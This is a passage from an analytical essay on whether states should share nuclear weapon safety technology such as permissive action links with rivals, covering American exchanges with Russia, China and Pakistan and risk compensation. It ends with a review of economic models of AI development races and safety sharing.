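After the joint TOBOS project ended, the Russian Ministry of Defence began installing some of the technologies at its own facilities, according to Sviridov, who worked on the project and was proud of it. Nobody has published figures on how many warheads the equipment monitors. Still, the ministry's adoption of the equipment is better evidence than the warm words in most accounts of the period, because it had no obligation to keep using it.

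Russia's caution meant that two teams solved the same problem in parallel. Because of this duplication, though, the Russian engineers understood their system completely and could repair or change it after the Americans left.

### How the exchange ended

The governments renewed the agreement in 2000 and added warhead dismantlement in what White called a deliberately ambiguous statement. The laboratories used it to study how one country could confirm that another was taking warheads apart. An inspector has to be able to tell a real warhead from a fake, and Rodion Voznyuk of the Snezhinsk institute told Hecker that it is hard to stay at the level of concepts because "you have to get specific". The Russian scientists also wanted to work on computer models of dismantlement, but the authorities refused, and in 2003 they told the institutes not to sign new contracts.

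The agreement lapsed in 2005, and the remaining work ended by 2009. Participants disagree about why. Several Americans from Sandia blamed their own side for adding arms control and other subjects until the exchange lost its focus on safety. Others pointed to Russian security services or to American demands over legal liability. All of these probably contributed. The scientists had found a set of subjects that both governments would tolerate, but when the programme moved beyond it, the trust they had built was not enough to sustain work on the new subjects.

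Bunn and Kovchegin (2018) write in *Nuclear security in Russia* that the United States and Russia suspended nearly all their remaining cooperation on nuclear security in 2014. Since then the United States has known much less about how Russia protects its weapons and materials.

### Distance from the warhead

The engineers could most easily share safety measures without revealing secrets when the measure stayed outside the warhead, as a blanket or a fence does, or when they passed on only an idea, as McNaughton did. This became harder the more closely the help concerned the weapon's own parts. A pit container required two sensitive numbers, and a safer French trigger required advice on the trigger itself. American officials therefore had good reason to fear explaining an advanced lock, which designers build into the warhead. The experience with blankets and inventories doesn't show that they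 could have explained one safely.

Computers pose the same difficulty. A weapon laboratory can use a fast computer to study how a warhead behaves in a fire or to design a better warhead, and the supplier has no practical way to allow one use without the other. France asked for a powerful American computer in 1973, and Russian officials believed in the 1990s that the United States had promised them fast ones. American export rules stood in the way in both cases, and Freedman recalled that the refusal was a sore point with Russia for years.

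No major leak of warhead secrets from any of these exchanges has come to light. That is only mildly reassuring, because the people who would know have strong reasons to keep quiet, and most of the published accounts come from participants who believed in the work. Ullman's officials admitted that they couldn't tell.

The larger limitation is that France was an ally, and the United States was deliberately helping it to build better weapons. If an American engineer said too much, the French force became somewhat stronger, which Nixon wanted anyway. The French programme can show how information leaks under a question-and-answer rule, but it is not evidence that a government would be wise to run the same risk with an enemy.

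Russia in the 1990s is a closer comparison, though not by much. It was short of money, its government wanted good relations with Washington, and Sandia's managers were spending most of their budget for the work in Russian laboratories. Its warheads were also fully developed. Vorontsova recalled that early contacts had reassured her institute that neither country had a critical advantage in its designs, so each had little to gain from the other's secrets. She nonetheless concluded that the exchange had shown sensitive cooperation to be possible "in the absence of political friendship". Some of the work did continue as relations soured in the exchange's later years. But the two sides had built their procedures and friendships before then, and they could not keep the exchange going once relations were bad.

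The Soviet Union of 1962 was a real rival, with missiles aimed at American cities, and it received the least, only a non-technical description of a lock. None of these cases shows the United States giving a complex device for the inside of a warhead to a government it seriously feared.

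## Will a rival accept the help? China and Pakistan

Chinese weapon scientists asked the United States for permissive action links in the early 1980s. Harold Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos to run a nuclear company, General Atomics, carried their request to Washington. Hecker traces the contact to a banquet in Washington in January 1979, where a Chinese physicist whom Agnew knew as K. C. Wang asked Agnew what interested him. Agnew, who did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb, answered "defense science".

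Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who was close to the weapons programme, later invited Agnew to China. In 1982 Agnew became the first Westerner to visit the Lop Nur test site, where he walked through the tunnels and picked up rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse. His hosts asked him a lot about American weapons, and he said afterwards that he had told them very little. But he passed on their request for help with PALs.

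The Department of Energy, which owns the American weapon laboratories, refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This was a poor reason, because the treaty's broad ban on assistance does not cover help to China. The secrecy rules in the Atomic Energy Act would have been a better one. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted, which may help explain why he was still arguing in 2007 that every nuclear power should have the locks.

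### What China wanted

Ding describes Chinese requests for PALs after June 1989, when the army had crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square and the leadership had new reason to worry about who controlled its warheads. Agnew's visit shows that China was interested before the crisis, and it was still interested in 1994, when Chinese specialists told Hecker's group that they particularly wanted to work on safety and security features built into the weapons themselves.

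China seems to have needed the help. Hecker and his colleagues concluded that year that Chinese designers had concentrated on making weapons reliable and had relied on strict handling rules for safety. The warheads apparently did not use insensitive high explosive. They also did not seem to be "one-point safe", so a bullet that set off the explosive in one place might have caused a nuclear explosion.

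Chinese officials let American visitors see a great deal. In June 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and several other weapon sites. Two were weapon scientists: John Hopkins, who led the weapons programme at Los Alamos, and his wife Adele, a chemist. The other three, including Danny Stillman, were connected with foreign intelligence, and Hecker writes that their hosts knew this. Ding mentions nine visits by American scientists during this period, but the programme may have been narrower than that suggests, because the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Blocks Book* attributes nine trips in the 1990s to Stillman, six of them after he retired in 1993. Stillman described what he had learned in a 506-page manuscript, and the CIA blocked 23 sections of it. Chinese officials who suspected their guests of gathering intelligence were therefore right about at least some of them.

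In February 1994 Yang brought a Chinese group to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. It included General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in military research, and Hu Side, who soon became head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's nuclear weapon laboratory. The visitors also asked to see the Nevada Test Site, since Americans had seen Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused.

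### What Washington allowed

Hecker returned the visit in October 1994 with four colleagues. During their week at the Academy's headquarters in Mianyang, its scientists exploded a device at Lop Nur without telling the visitors. The test helped China develop a more advanced generation of warheads, which was what cautious officials in Washington worried about.

After the trip, Hecker recommended that the two countries' laboratories begin with basic science, converting military research to civilian uses, controlling nuclear materials, and weapon safety. The State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the control of materials, and officials from six parts of the government supervised it. Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, supported Hecker, but Hecker recalls that most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and about China's possible links with the missile and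 nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's part of the exchange, describes it in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. The programme was much smaller than the Russian one, and no American money went to China. Its main project, in the summer of 1998, was a demonstration of how to protect and keep track of nuclear material. The Chinese provided a vault-like room at a civilian institute near Beijing, the material, and instruments for measuring it. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software. The aim was to show Chinese officials how the parts worked together as a system.

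China did receive these basic methods, but the weapon scientists had been asking for something else. Hu later told Hecker that only about 100 of the Academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting and accounting for material.

The exchange was also slow. The laboratories held their first workshops in fiscal years 1996 and 1997, and by June 1998 Chinese scientists were still reviewing a shared glossary of terms for protecting nuclear material. Ding reports that participants confused PALs with another system. The American and Russian engineers who worked together on warhead containers would have been very unlikely to make that mistake.

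Chinese scientists had secrets to protect too. In 1996 the Americans proposed that both countries record the ground tremors from mining blasts, to make it easier to tell mining from a nuclear test. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the data might help someone work out how powerful those tests had been. The fear makes sense, since a seismologist who knows how strongly the local rock carries the shock of an ordinary blast can use old recordings to estimate the size of a past explosion more accurately.

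Hecker thinks American critics misunderstood what China wanted from the exchanges. He believes its scientists were less interested in particular secrets than in how Americans organised research, trained people and checked computer models against experiments. The Academy has since rebuilt itself along American lines, with its own graduate school. Hecker presents this as evidence of Chinese ability and still believes cooperation was right. Someone more worried about Chinese weapons could draw a different lesson, because a visitor can learn how to run a better weapons laboratory without hearing anything classified.

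### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its inquiry to include the weapon laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a modern American warhead for submarine missiles.

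The committee's report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. According to Brandt and Hecker, it also alleged that China used the laboratory exchange as an intelligence tool. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* replies that elaborate controls had governed contacts between the scientists from the beginning.

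The timing supports this reply. The informant came forward in 1995, before the first workshops, so the formal programme can't have been the source of what he revealed. The earlier visits, which went back to 1978, are harder to rule out. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence and judged that China had obtained classified information by espionage, which had probably sped up its work. The panel thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts properly, because they might be valuable for the safety and control of weapons.

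Few people in Washington wanted that. In March 1999 the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist at Los Alamos whom the FBI suspected of spying. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. By then American agencies were discouraging contact with Chinese scientists, and China had broken off relations with the weapon laboratories.

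The attempt to restart the exchange failed over the wording of a letter. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American agency responsible for the laboratories, wrote to General Qian offering to resume. Qian wanted the letter to state that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. After several attempts, Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree only to "legal", because the Cox report had persuaded too many officials that the cooperation had not been beneficial. He told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

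Hu told Hecker why they wouldn't. The Chinese public had largely believed the Cox report, so scientists who had regarded themselves as the founders of their country's deterrent found that even relatives and friends thought they had copied it. Qian and Hu felt this personally. An official American letter would have helped clear their names without revealing any secret, but President Obama's administration didn't sign one either.

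### The contact that remains

After China broke with the weapon laboratories, its civilian institutes could still work with Americans. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material near the venues and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites. Hecker believes better practices spread from the civilian institutes to the weapon complex, but he concedes that the Americans can't be sure how far, since they lost their direct contacts there.

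Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, proposed resuming the laboratory exchange with less sensitive subjects, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The exchange did not resume, but Stanford's programme of 2014–2020 brought some of the Academy's specialists back into regular discussion with Americans.

Its organisers avoided technology almost entirely. Brandt and Hecker write that China could by then build whatever security system it considered essential, so it was more useful to discuss what the system should protect against. In the early workshops, participants analysed how terrorists might smuggle nuclear material or build a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosive. They later used tabletop exercises, in which mixed groups talked through an imaginary attack, and then turned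 to how inspectors might verify the dismantling of North Korea's weapons. American officials were increasingly worried about losing intellectual property, and they had little to object to in this approach. The pandemic stopped the meetings in early 2020.

The unofficial dialogue that NTI helped to host in July 2026 was similar. Experts from research centres and technical institutes spent two days discussing new risks to nuclear security, but they had no authority to exchange equipment or warhead know-how. Hecker calls official military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters "essentially nonexistent".

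China has done much of the work alone. Its scientists told Hecker in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. According to a history of the programme that Hecker cites, they tested a device with insensitive high explosive in July 1996. Withholding American help may have delayed this improvement by some years but did not prevent it, and it meant that Americans learned less about the result.

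### A hundred million dollars for Pakistan

After Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998, the United States worried less about the warheads themselves than about who might end up with them, especially once the army seized power in October 1999. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made this fear more specific. A few weeks before the attacks, two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan.

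Pakistan's rulers feared that the United States might threaten their nuclear forces. When President Pervez Musharraf explained on television that September why he would side with Washington, he said that a wrong decision could endanger the country's nuclear and missile forces, among other things. Soon afterwards, he accepted American help in guarding those forces.

By November 2007, when Sanger and Broad revealed the programme, the United States had spent almost $100 million on it over about six years, hidden in secret parts of the American budget. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistani personnel trained in the United States. The Americans were also paying for a training centre in Pakistan, which was due to open that year but was far from finished.

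All this equipment stayed outside the warhead, and Pakistan could use it without telling the Americans much. Pakistan kept them away from its sensitive sites because a visit might have revealed where the weapons were or how much new bomb material it was making. American officials therefore could not fully check how Pakistan was using the equipment they had bought. Russia had imposed similar limits when it installed American fences itself, but Russian and American engineers came to know each other through other projects, and little of that happened in Pakistan.

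The *New York Times* had known about the programme for more than three years but held back its article at the Bush administration's request. The secrecy also suited Musharraf, whose opponents could easily have accused him of letting the Americans near the bomb. The newspaper published the article two weeks after he declared a state of emergency, when people in Washington were again asking who controlled Pakistan's arsenal.

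### The hidden switch

The Bush administration considered offering PALs too. The State Department had legal objections. According to Sanger and Broad, Pakistani officials also objected, because they suspected that an American device inside their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn the weapons off.

This suspicion is unusually hard to remove because a PAL is already a device for stopping a weapon from working. A Pakistani engineer who received a finished lock would have to confirm that it responded only to his own code. Taking it apart might reveal secrets that Washington wants to protect, and would not show whether the next lock had a hidden circuit. Russian experts had settled a milder version of this worry by reading the code of the American inventory software, but that software did not control whether a warhead would explode.

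A government can sensibly refuse the lock even if it thinks a hidden switch is unlikely. Suppose the lock would eliminate a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an unauthorized explosion, or about 2 per cent over 20 years. Suppose also that Pakistani planners see a 5 per cent chance that the lock contains a switch, and a 50 per cent chance that the Americans would use it in a crisis if it did. The chance of losing the arsenal when it is most needed is 5% × 50%, or 2.5 per cent. If the planners consider losing the arsenal as bad as an unauthorized explosion, they should turn the lock down. An American who knows there is no switch will see only the 2 per cent benefit and may find the refusal baffling.

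This fits the account of the talks given by Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who worked in the organisation that manages Pakistan's arsenal. He recalls that the Americans wanted details of Pakistani weapon designs, while the Pakistanis wanted only the concept of the lock. Both positions were reasonable. An engineer fitting an advanced lock has to know where the arming circuits run and how much room there is, but anyone planning to disable or seize the weapon would want the same information. Pakistan could build its own lock from the concept alone and be sure of what was in it.

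That may be roughly what happened. American officials said they had shared ideas about safeguards, and Pakistani officials have since said their weapons have code locks of Pakistani design. Outsiders can't inspect those locks or tell how much American advice influenced their design.

### Was trust between engineers the obstacle?

Ding's explanation for both cases is that neither Chinese nor Pakistani engineers had close enough ties with Americans to learn the tacit knowledge behind an advanced lock. Some of the evidence from China fits this explanation, since the scientists were still agreeing on a glossary and were far from designing a lock together. Los Alamos planned its programme on a similar theory, hoping that joint work in subjects such as environmental science would build enough trust for later talks on weapon safety.

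But Ding's theory covers cases where a government wants to share, and the American government gave little sign of wanting to share locks with China. It refused the request that Agnew brought back, and in 1994 it left weapon safety out of the programme, although both Hecker and the Chinese had asked for it. The people who wanted to share worked mainly in or around the laboratories. The theory predicts that American engineers would have failed to explain an advanced lock to Chinese engineers, but they never got as far as trying.

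Ding could answer that weak ties made Washington unwilling, because officials who don't know the people on the other side expect them to steal secrets. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the dates very well. Los Alamos had been in touch with Chinese weapon scientists since about 1980, eight years before its first big joint experiment with Soviet ones. The Russian relationship was nevertheless much closer by 1994, because Washington wanted closer ties after the Soviet collapse and had let the laboratories start dozens of projects and paid for them.

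Washington also had a reason unrelated to trust for treating the two countries differently. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests, against 715 by the Soviet Union and more than 1,000 by the United States. Chinese designers might therefore have learned a lot from an American's careless remark, whereas Russian designers had little to learn from one.

The law explains less than officials suggested. It was a real reason to refuse Pakistan, but it restricted help to Russia as much as help to China, and Nixon's officials found a way round it when he wanted to help France.

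Political risk explains the end of the Chinese programme and the Bush administration's refusal to call it beneficial very well. It explains the 1982 refusal much less well, because Washington and Beijing were then working together against the Soviet Union and scientific exchanges were booming.

How the recipient stores its weapons may also matter. A country that keeps its warheads apart from its missiles needs locks less urgently, and both China and Pakistan seem to have done this for much of the period, though China has since been moving away from it. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, describes a command system built mainly for land-based missiles that had to adapt to mobile launchers and, soon, to missile submarines, which carry their warheads far from any central store. But storage can't be the main reason China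 got no American locks, because China asked for them anyway.

### Complexity, secrecy and time

The vault demonstration near Beijing raises a more awkward problem for Ding. Its sensors, alarms, measuring instruments and accounting software had to work together, which makes it fairly complex by his definition, yet Americans and Chinese built it together despite their weak ties. Like the goggles and helicopters in Pakistan and most of the successful work in Russia, it revealed nothing about a warhead. A technology's distance from the warhead therefore predicts whether it was shared at least as well as its complexity does. The two are easy to confuse because the most complex locks are also the ones buried deepest in the weapon.

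Ding's theory rests mainly on two successes and two failures, and four cases can fit many explanations. Suppose someone listed ten irrelevant features and tossed a coin to decide whether each case had each feature. Any one feature would have a 1-in-16 chance of being present in both successes and absent in both failures, and the chance that at least one of the ten would fit that pattern is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48 per cent. Ding also examines how each transfer went, and details such as the confused talk about PALs are stronger evidence than the pattern. The United States was the giver in all four cases, so a peculiarity of American law or politics could be behind all four results.

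Complexity is also hard to separate from the passage of time. The only simple PAL in the comparison dates from the early 1960s, and all the complex devices date from the 1990s or later. In between, governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American officials accumulated decades of warhead secrets. Either change could have made sharing harder even if locks had stayed simple.

The Pakistani case may support Ding's claim that simplicity matters. If American officials did share the idea of a coded lock after 2001, and Pakistani engineers did build one, then a simple idea still passed between wary governments 40 years after the Soviet case. However, a case that Ding counts as a failure would then be a partial success. The evidence consists of statements by officials on both sides, who had good reason to be reassuring.

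A transfer by another country would be a better test of Ding's theory, and Russia may have made one. Hecker's group suspected in 1994 that China had already received Russian help with PALs. The two countries' weapon institutes had begun working together only in 1992, after more than 30 years apart. If Russian engineers passed on an advanced lock within two years, close ties are less necessary than Ding thinks, unless older Chinese scientists, many of whom had worked with Soviet colleagues in the 1950s, still had friends there. A transfer of only a simple lock, or no transfer at all, would be consistent with his theory. Very little about this cooperation is public, and what Hecker has found in Russian sources mostly concerns weapon science rather than safety.

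## Does safety help make the recipient safer or bolder?

If Pakistan did build its locks from an American idea, the United States benefited only if Pakistan's army then handled its weapons no more dangerously than before. People who feel safer sometimes take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. The American officials who opposed telling Moscow about locks expected a government to do the same. Most of the evidence on risk compensation concerns cars.

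### Car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have several safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windshield that resists penetration, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether these features had saved lives. He worked out how road deaths before the rules had varied with income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers and other factors. He used this to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and compared the prediction with the actual deaths.

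Peltzman's most confident conclusion was that car safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). In his analysis, fewer people died inside cars but more died outside them. He explained this by arguing that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash will drive faster or less carefully. The abstract of his monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), more cautiously describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

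A state that gives a rival safety technology is in the position of the pedestrians in Peltzman's account of car safety. Drivers with safer cars are better protected and arrive sooner because they drive faster, which puts pedestrians at greater risk without giving them any of the protection.

Later studies did not support Peltzman well. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several researchers had found large reductions in occupants' deaths, whereas Peltzman had relied on trends in published totals. Such totals mix old cars with new ones, so they cannot show whether the drivers of the safer cars were the ones hitting pedestrians. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used better data, which covered 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978, and allowed for each vehicle's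 type and age. Cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. The study estimated about 37,000 fewer deaths in total.

Economists continued to debate the claim that safer cars lead to more dangerous driving. Graham and Garber (1984) re-examined it in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, as did Keeler (1993) in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*. Drivers may well offset part of a safety gain by driving less carefully, but the evidence that they offset all of it is weak.

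### A recipient's choice

Governments may respond more strongly than drivers, and a small model with invented numbers shows how much the strength of the response matters. A recipient chooses *x*, the share of its missiles that it keeps on alert. The chance of an accident each year is *kx*², so doubling the share quadruples the risk. The recipient loses 10 units if an accident happens. At first *k* is 0.4 and *x* is 0.25, so the risk is 0.4 × 0.25², or 2.5 per cent. Then a rival's safety help halves *k* to 0.2.

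If the recipient can't change *x*, the risk falls to 0.2 × 0.25², or 1.25 per cent. Advocates of sharing usually have this case in mind.

A recipient that is free to choose will raise *x* until the benefit of putting slightly more missiles on alert equals the extra expected loss. The expected loss is 10*kx*², which grows at the rate 20*kx*. The result depends on how the benefit grows:

- If the benefit is 0.5 ln *x*, each additional missile on alert is worth less than the one before. The benefit grows at the rate 0.5/*x*, and setting 0.5/*x* = 20*kx* gives *kx*² = 0.025. But *kx*² is the accident risk, so the risk is 2.5 per cent whatever the value of *k*. The recipient raises *x* to about 0.35 and uses up the whole safety gain.
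- If the benefit is 2*x*, each additional missile is worth as much as the last. Setting 2 = 20*kx* gives *x* = 0.1/*k*, so halving *k* doubles *x* to 0.5. The risk becomes 0.2 × 0.5², or 5 per cent.

If an accident would cost the giver 100 units, as in the earlier example, the three responses have these consequences:

| Case | Share on alert | Yearly accident risk | Giver's expected yearly loss |
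|---|---|---|---|
| Before the help | 0.25 | 2.5% | 2.5 units |
| Help, *x* cannot change | 0.25 | 1.25% | 1.25 units |
| Help, benefit 0.5 ln *x* | 0.35 | 2.5% | 2.5 units |
| Help, benefit 2*x* | 0.50 | 5% | 5 units |

The giver can tolerate some extra boldness from the recipient. It ends up worse off only if the recipient puts over 41 per cent more missiles on alert, because 1.41² is about 2, which cancels the halving of *k*.

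The giver can't tell in advance which kind of recipient it is helping, because both kinds keep a quarter of their missiles on alert before the help arrives. The giver can't judge by the recipient's enthusiasm either. For a recipient with a benefit of 2*x*, benefit minus expected loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5 units, so it welcomes the help even though the help doubles the danger to the giver.

If *x* is limited, the help can still reduce the risk. Suppose the recipient has only enough launchers to put 30 per cent of its missiles on alert. The risk after the help is then 0.2 × 0.3², or 1.8 per cent, which is an improvement even for the recipient that would have preferred 50 per cent.

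### Soviet and Pakistani readiness

Soviet land-based missiles became much readier for use in the years when locks were spreading. In the early 1960s, crews needed hours to fuel most of them. By the 1970s, hundreds stood fuelled in silos with their warheads attached. Soviet leaders had reasons for this change that were unrelated to locks, though it resembles what the American objectors had predicted. Soviet engineers had developed fuels that could stay in a missile for years, and the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which could hit slow-launching Soviet missiles before they left the ground.

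Other Soviet weapons changed less. Moscow did not keep armed bombers on constant alert as the Americans did, and it kept many of its shorter-range warheads in guarded depots. If a lack of locks had been the main reason Soviet commanders kept weapons at low readiness, these weapons would probably have been made readier too. Outsiders don't know exactly when each type of weapon received its lock, so they can't check whether readiness rose just afterwards.

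For Pakistan, the most useful evidence predates the American help. In the summer of 1999, Pakistani and Indian troops were fighting near Kargil in Kashmir. Bruce Riedel, who worked for President Clinton at the time, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for possible deployment. Pakistani leaders have denied it. If Riedel is right, Pakistan was willing to ready its weapons in a crisis without American advice on locks. In the earlier comparison of storage with deployment, locks reduced the overall risk if the recipient had more than a one-in-three chance of deploying without them. Kargil suggests that Pakistan's chance in a serious crisis was at least that high.

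The locks' effect on peacetime conduct is harder to judge. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a short-range missile for use against battlefield troops. Such a missile is of little use unless units near the border can get it quickly, and trust in the locks may have made Pakistani generals more comfortable with that. But they said they needed the missile because India was planning rapid conventional attacks. In both countries, fear of the enemy probably affected the weapons' readiness more than locks did.

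### The eight zeros

Officers can also leave a lock in place but make it useless. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) popularized Bruce Blair's claim that Minuteman crews had a launch code of eight zeros. When Blair asked Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, about the locks on these missiles, McNamara had thought they were working and was shocked to hear otherwise. The Air Force denied the story when the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

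Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's manuals. According to the manual in force in June 1973, the code switches would normally be set at 00000000. The launch checklist included turning the enable switch but had no step for entering a different code. The first such step appears in the March 1978 manual, after Strategic Air Command had installed new panels. From then on, the crew would receive the code with the launch order.

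Blair's argument is much stronger than the opposing one. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 also supports him. It describes the change as removing the enable code from the launch centre, which means that the crew had the code before then.

The same history explains why the command finally wanted a real lock. It was cutting the number of crews to save money, so the remaining officers would be on duty more often, and it planned to let one of the two officers on a shift sleep. The lock was meant to make up for weakening the two-person rule. This is the best-documented case of risk compensation in the nuclear record, but it is a mild one, because Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along, and a lock that nobody can open without an outside code is probably better protection than a second officer who is asleep.

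The outcome is worse if the leaders in the model make McNamara's mistake. Suppose they believe the locks have halved *k* and therefore double the share of missiles on alert to 0.5, but crews have set every code to zeros. Then *k* is still 0.4, and the risk is 0.4 × 0.5², or 10 per cent, four times what it was before the help. A giver that cannot visit the bases, as the Americans could not in Pakistan, has no way to rule this out.

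### Accidents that safety measures cause

Even a safety device that everyone uses properly can create new dangers. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a system with many closely connected parts, small failures can combine in ways its designers didn't foresee. A new safety device adds parts and connections, so it can prevent the accident it was designed for and still help to cause another.

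One of Sagan's examples is the B-52 that crashed in Greenland in 1968. It was flying near the American base at Thule to watch an early-warning radar and help prevent a false alarm. If Washington lost contact with the base, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked or communications had merely failed. But the bomber carried nuclear weapons. If one had exploded near the base, it could have destroyed the radar and looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

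In a later article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan explained why backup devices often provide less protection than engineers calculate. A single event may disable several of them. Staff may become careless because they expect someone else to catch their errors. Managers may also run the system harder because it has backups, which is another example of risk compensation.

The first problem can invalidate the stronglink calculation, which gets to one in a million only by assuming that the two switches fail independently. If one accident in 100,000 destroys both switches at once, the chance that both fail rises to about 11 in a million.

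Sagan's argument is stronger for a transferred device, because engineers may be fitting it into a weapon that the device's designers have never seen. The argument is also a reason to prefer simple devices, but it doesn't show that weapons would be safer without safety devices. At Goldsboro, several safety devices failed, but a simple switch still prevented a nuclear explosion. The United States has had many accidents with nuclear weapons, and none has produced a nuclear explosion.

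### Models of AI races

AI developers have another reason to use safety improvements to move faster: they fear that a rival will win. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe in which companies choose how powerful a system to build. A more powerful system is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster. If someone shares a safety breakthrough with everyone, systems at every level of power become safer. Companies then choose to build more powerful systems, and competition can wipe out the entire benefit.

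The exception is a company that is already building the most powerful system it can. Like a recipient with every missile already on alert, it cannot become bolder, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Small improvements may therefore do the most good at the least careful companies. Risk ends up higher than before only if the improvement works at every level of power and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination highly unlikely in practice.

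Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, apply similar reasoning to states. In their model, two rivals gain technical knowledge over time, and in each period they decide whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. Small safety improvements can raise the total risk by tempting a state to deploy a more dangerous version. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk, and that level is lower for bitter enemies. Moderate rivals need a larger improvement before they will try a more dangerous version, so the range in which help can raise the risk is wider for them. If this is right, hostility is a weaker reason to withhold safety knowledge than it seems.

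In their model, hostility also adds danger because a state that is behind but still has a chance will cut corners if it dreads its enemy's victory. Helping that state catch up then lowers the shared risk, although the same help raises the risk between moderate rivals. Sharing safety know-how that also makes AI systems more capable could therefore raise or lower the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among human players, who turned to unsafe development when they fell behind.

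In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the benefit of better safety research is lost when companies respond by moving faster. In the model, three companies race through the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Gan takes the starting risk of 75 per cent from another group's scenario, so the changes in risk are more informative than the levels. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive for everyone and the companies keep the same speed, the risk falls to 63 per cent. When the companies can adjust their speed, they raise the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent.

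The faster race also cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain from larger improvements. Gan's companies therefore fall between the first two responses in the worked model, closer to the recipient that doesn't change its behaviour. Sharing is still worthwhile on these figures, but a limit on speed reduces risk far more. If every company uses a quarter of its computing power for safety, the risk is about 54 per cent in a race and about 4 per cent under a common limit.

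Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh suggest that the kind of safety improvement matters. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms push a technology forward until the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, so lowering the danger makes them stop later. Suppose each step raises profits at a rate of 0.5, and the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, starts at zero and rises by 0.1 per step. The firms stop at step 5, where the two rates are equal, and the total chance of disaster by then is about 71 per cent. If a safety method halves the hazard at every step, they continue to step 10, and the total chance rises to about 92 per cent.

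Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a more hopeful effect, which is that faster safety research can make restraint easier to sustain. In their model, safety research advances at a constant fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and firms face a hazard only if they get ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at the rate α with its own capability and fall at the rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, where the hazard is constant, lasting restraint is possible if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), and all-out racing stops being an equilibrium if the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α.

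Take α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.8. The two thresholds are 0.5 and 1, so the firms might race or might hold back. Now compare two kinds of help:

- Faster safety research raises *g* to 0.7. The thresholds fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Staying level with safety research has become less of a sacrifice.
- A different method halves the hazard to 0.4 but leaves *g* at 0.5. The hazard is now below both thresholds, and lasting restraint is impossible.

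A giver should therefore be more willing to share methods that help a rival understand its next system before building it than methods that only reduce the danger of building systems it doesn't understand. In practice, methods will often do some of both.

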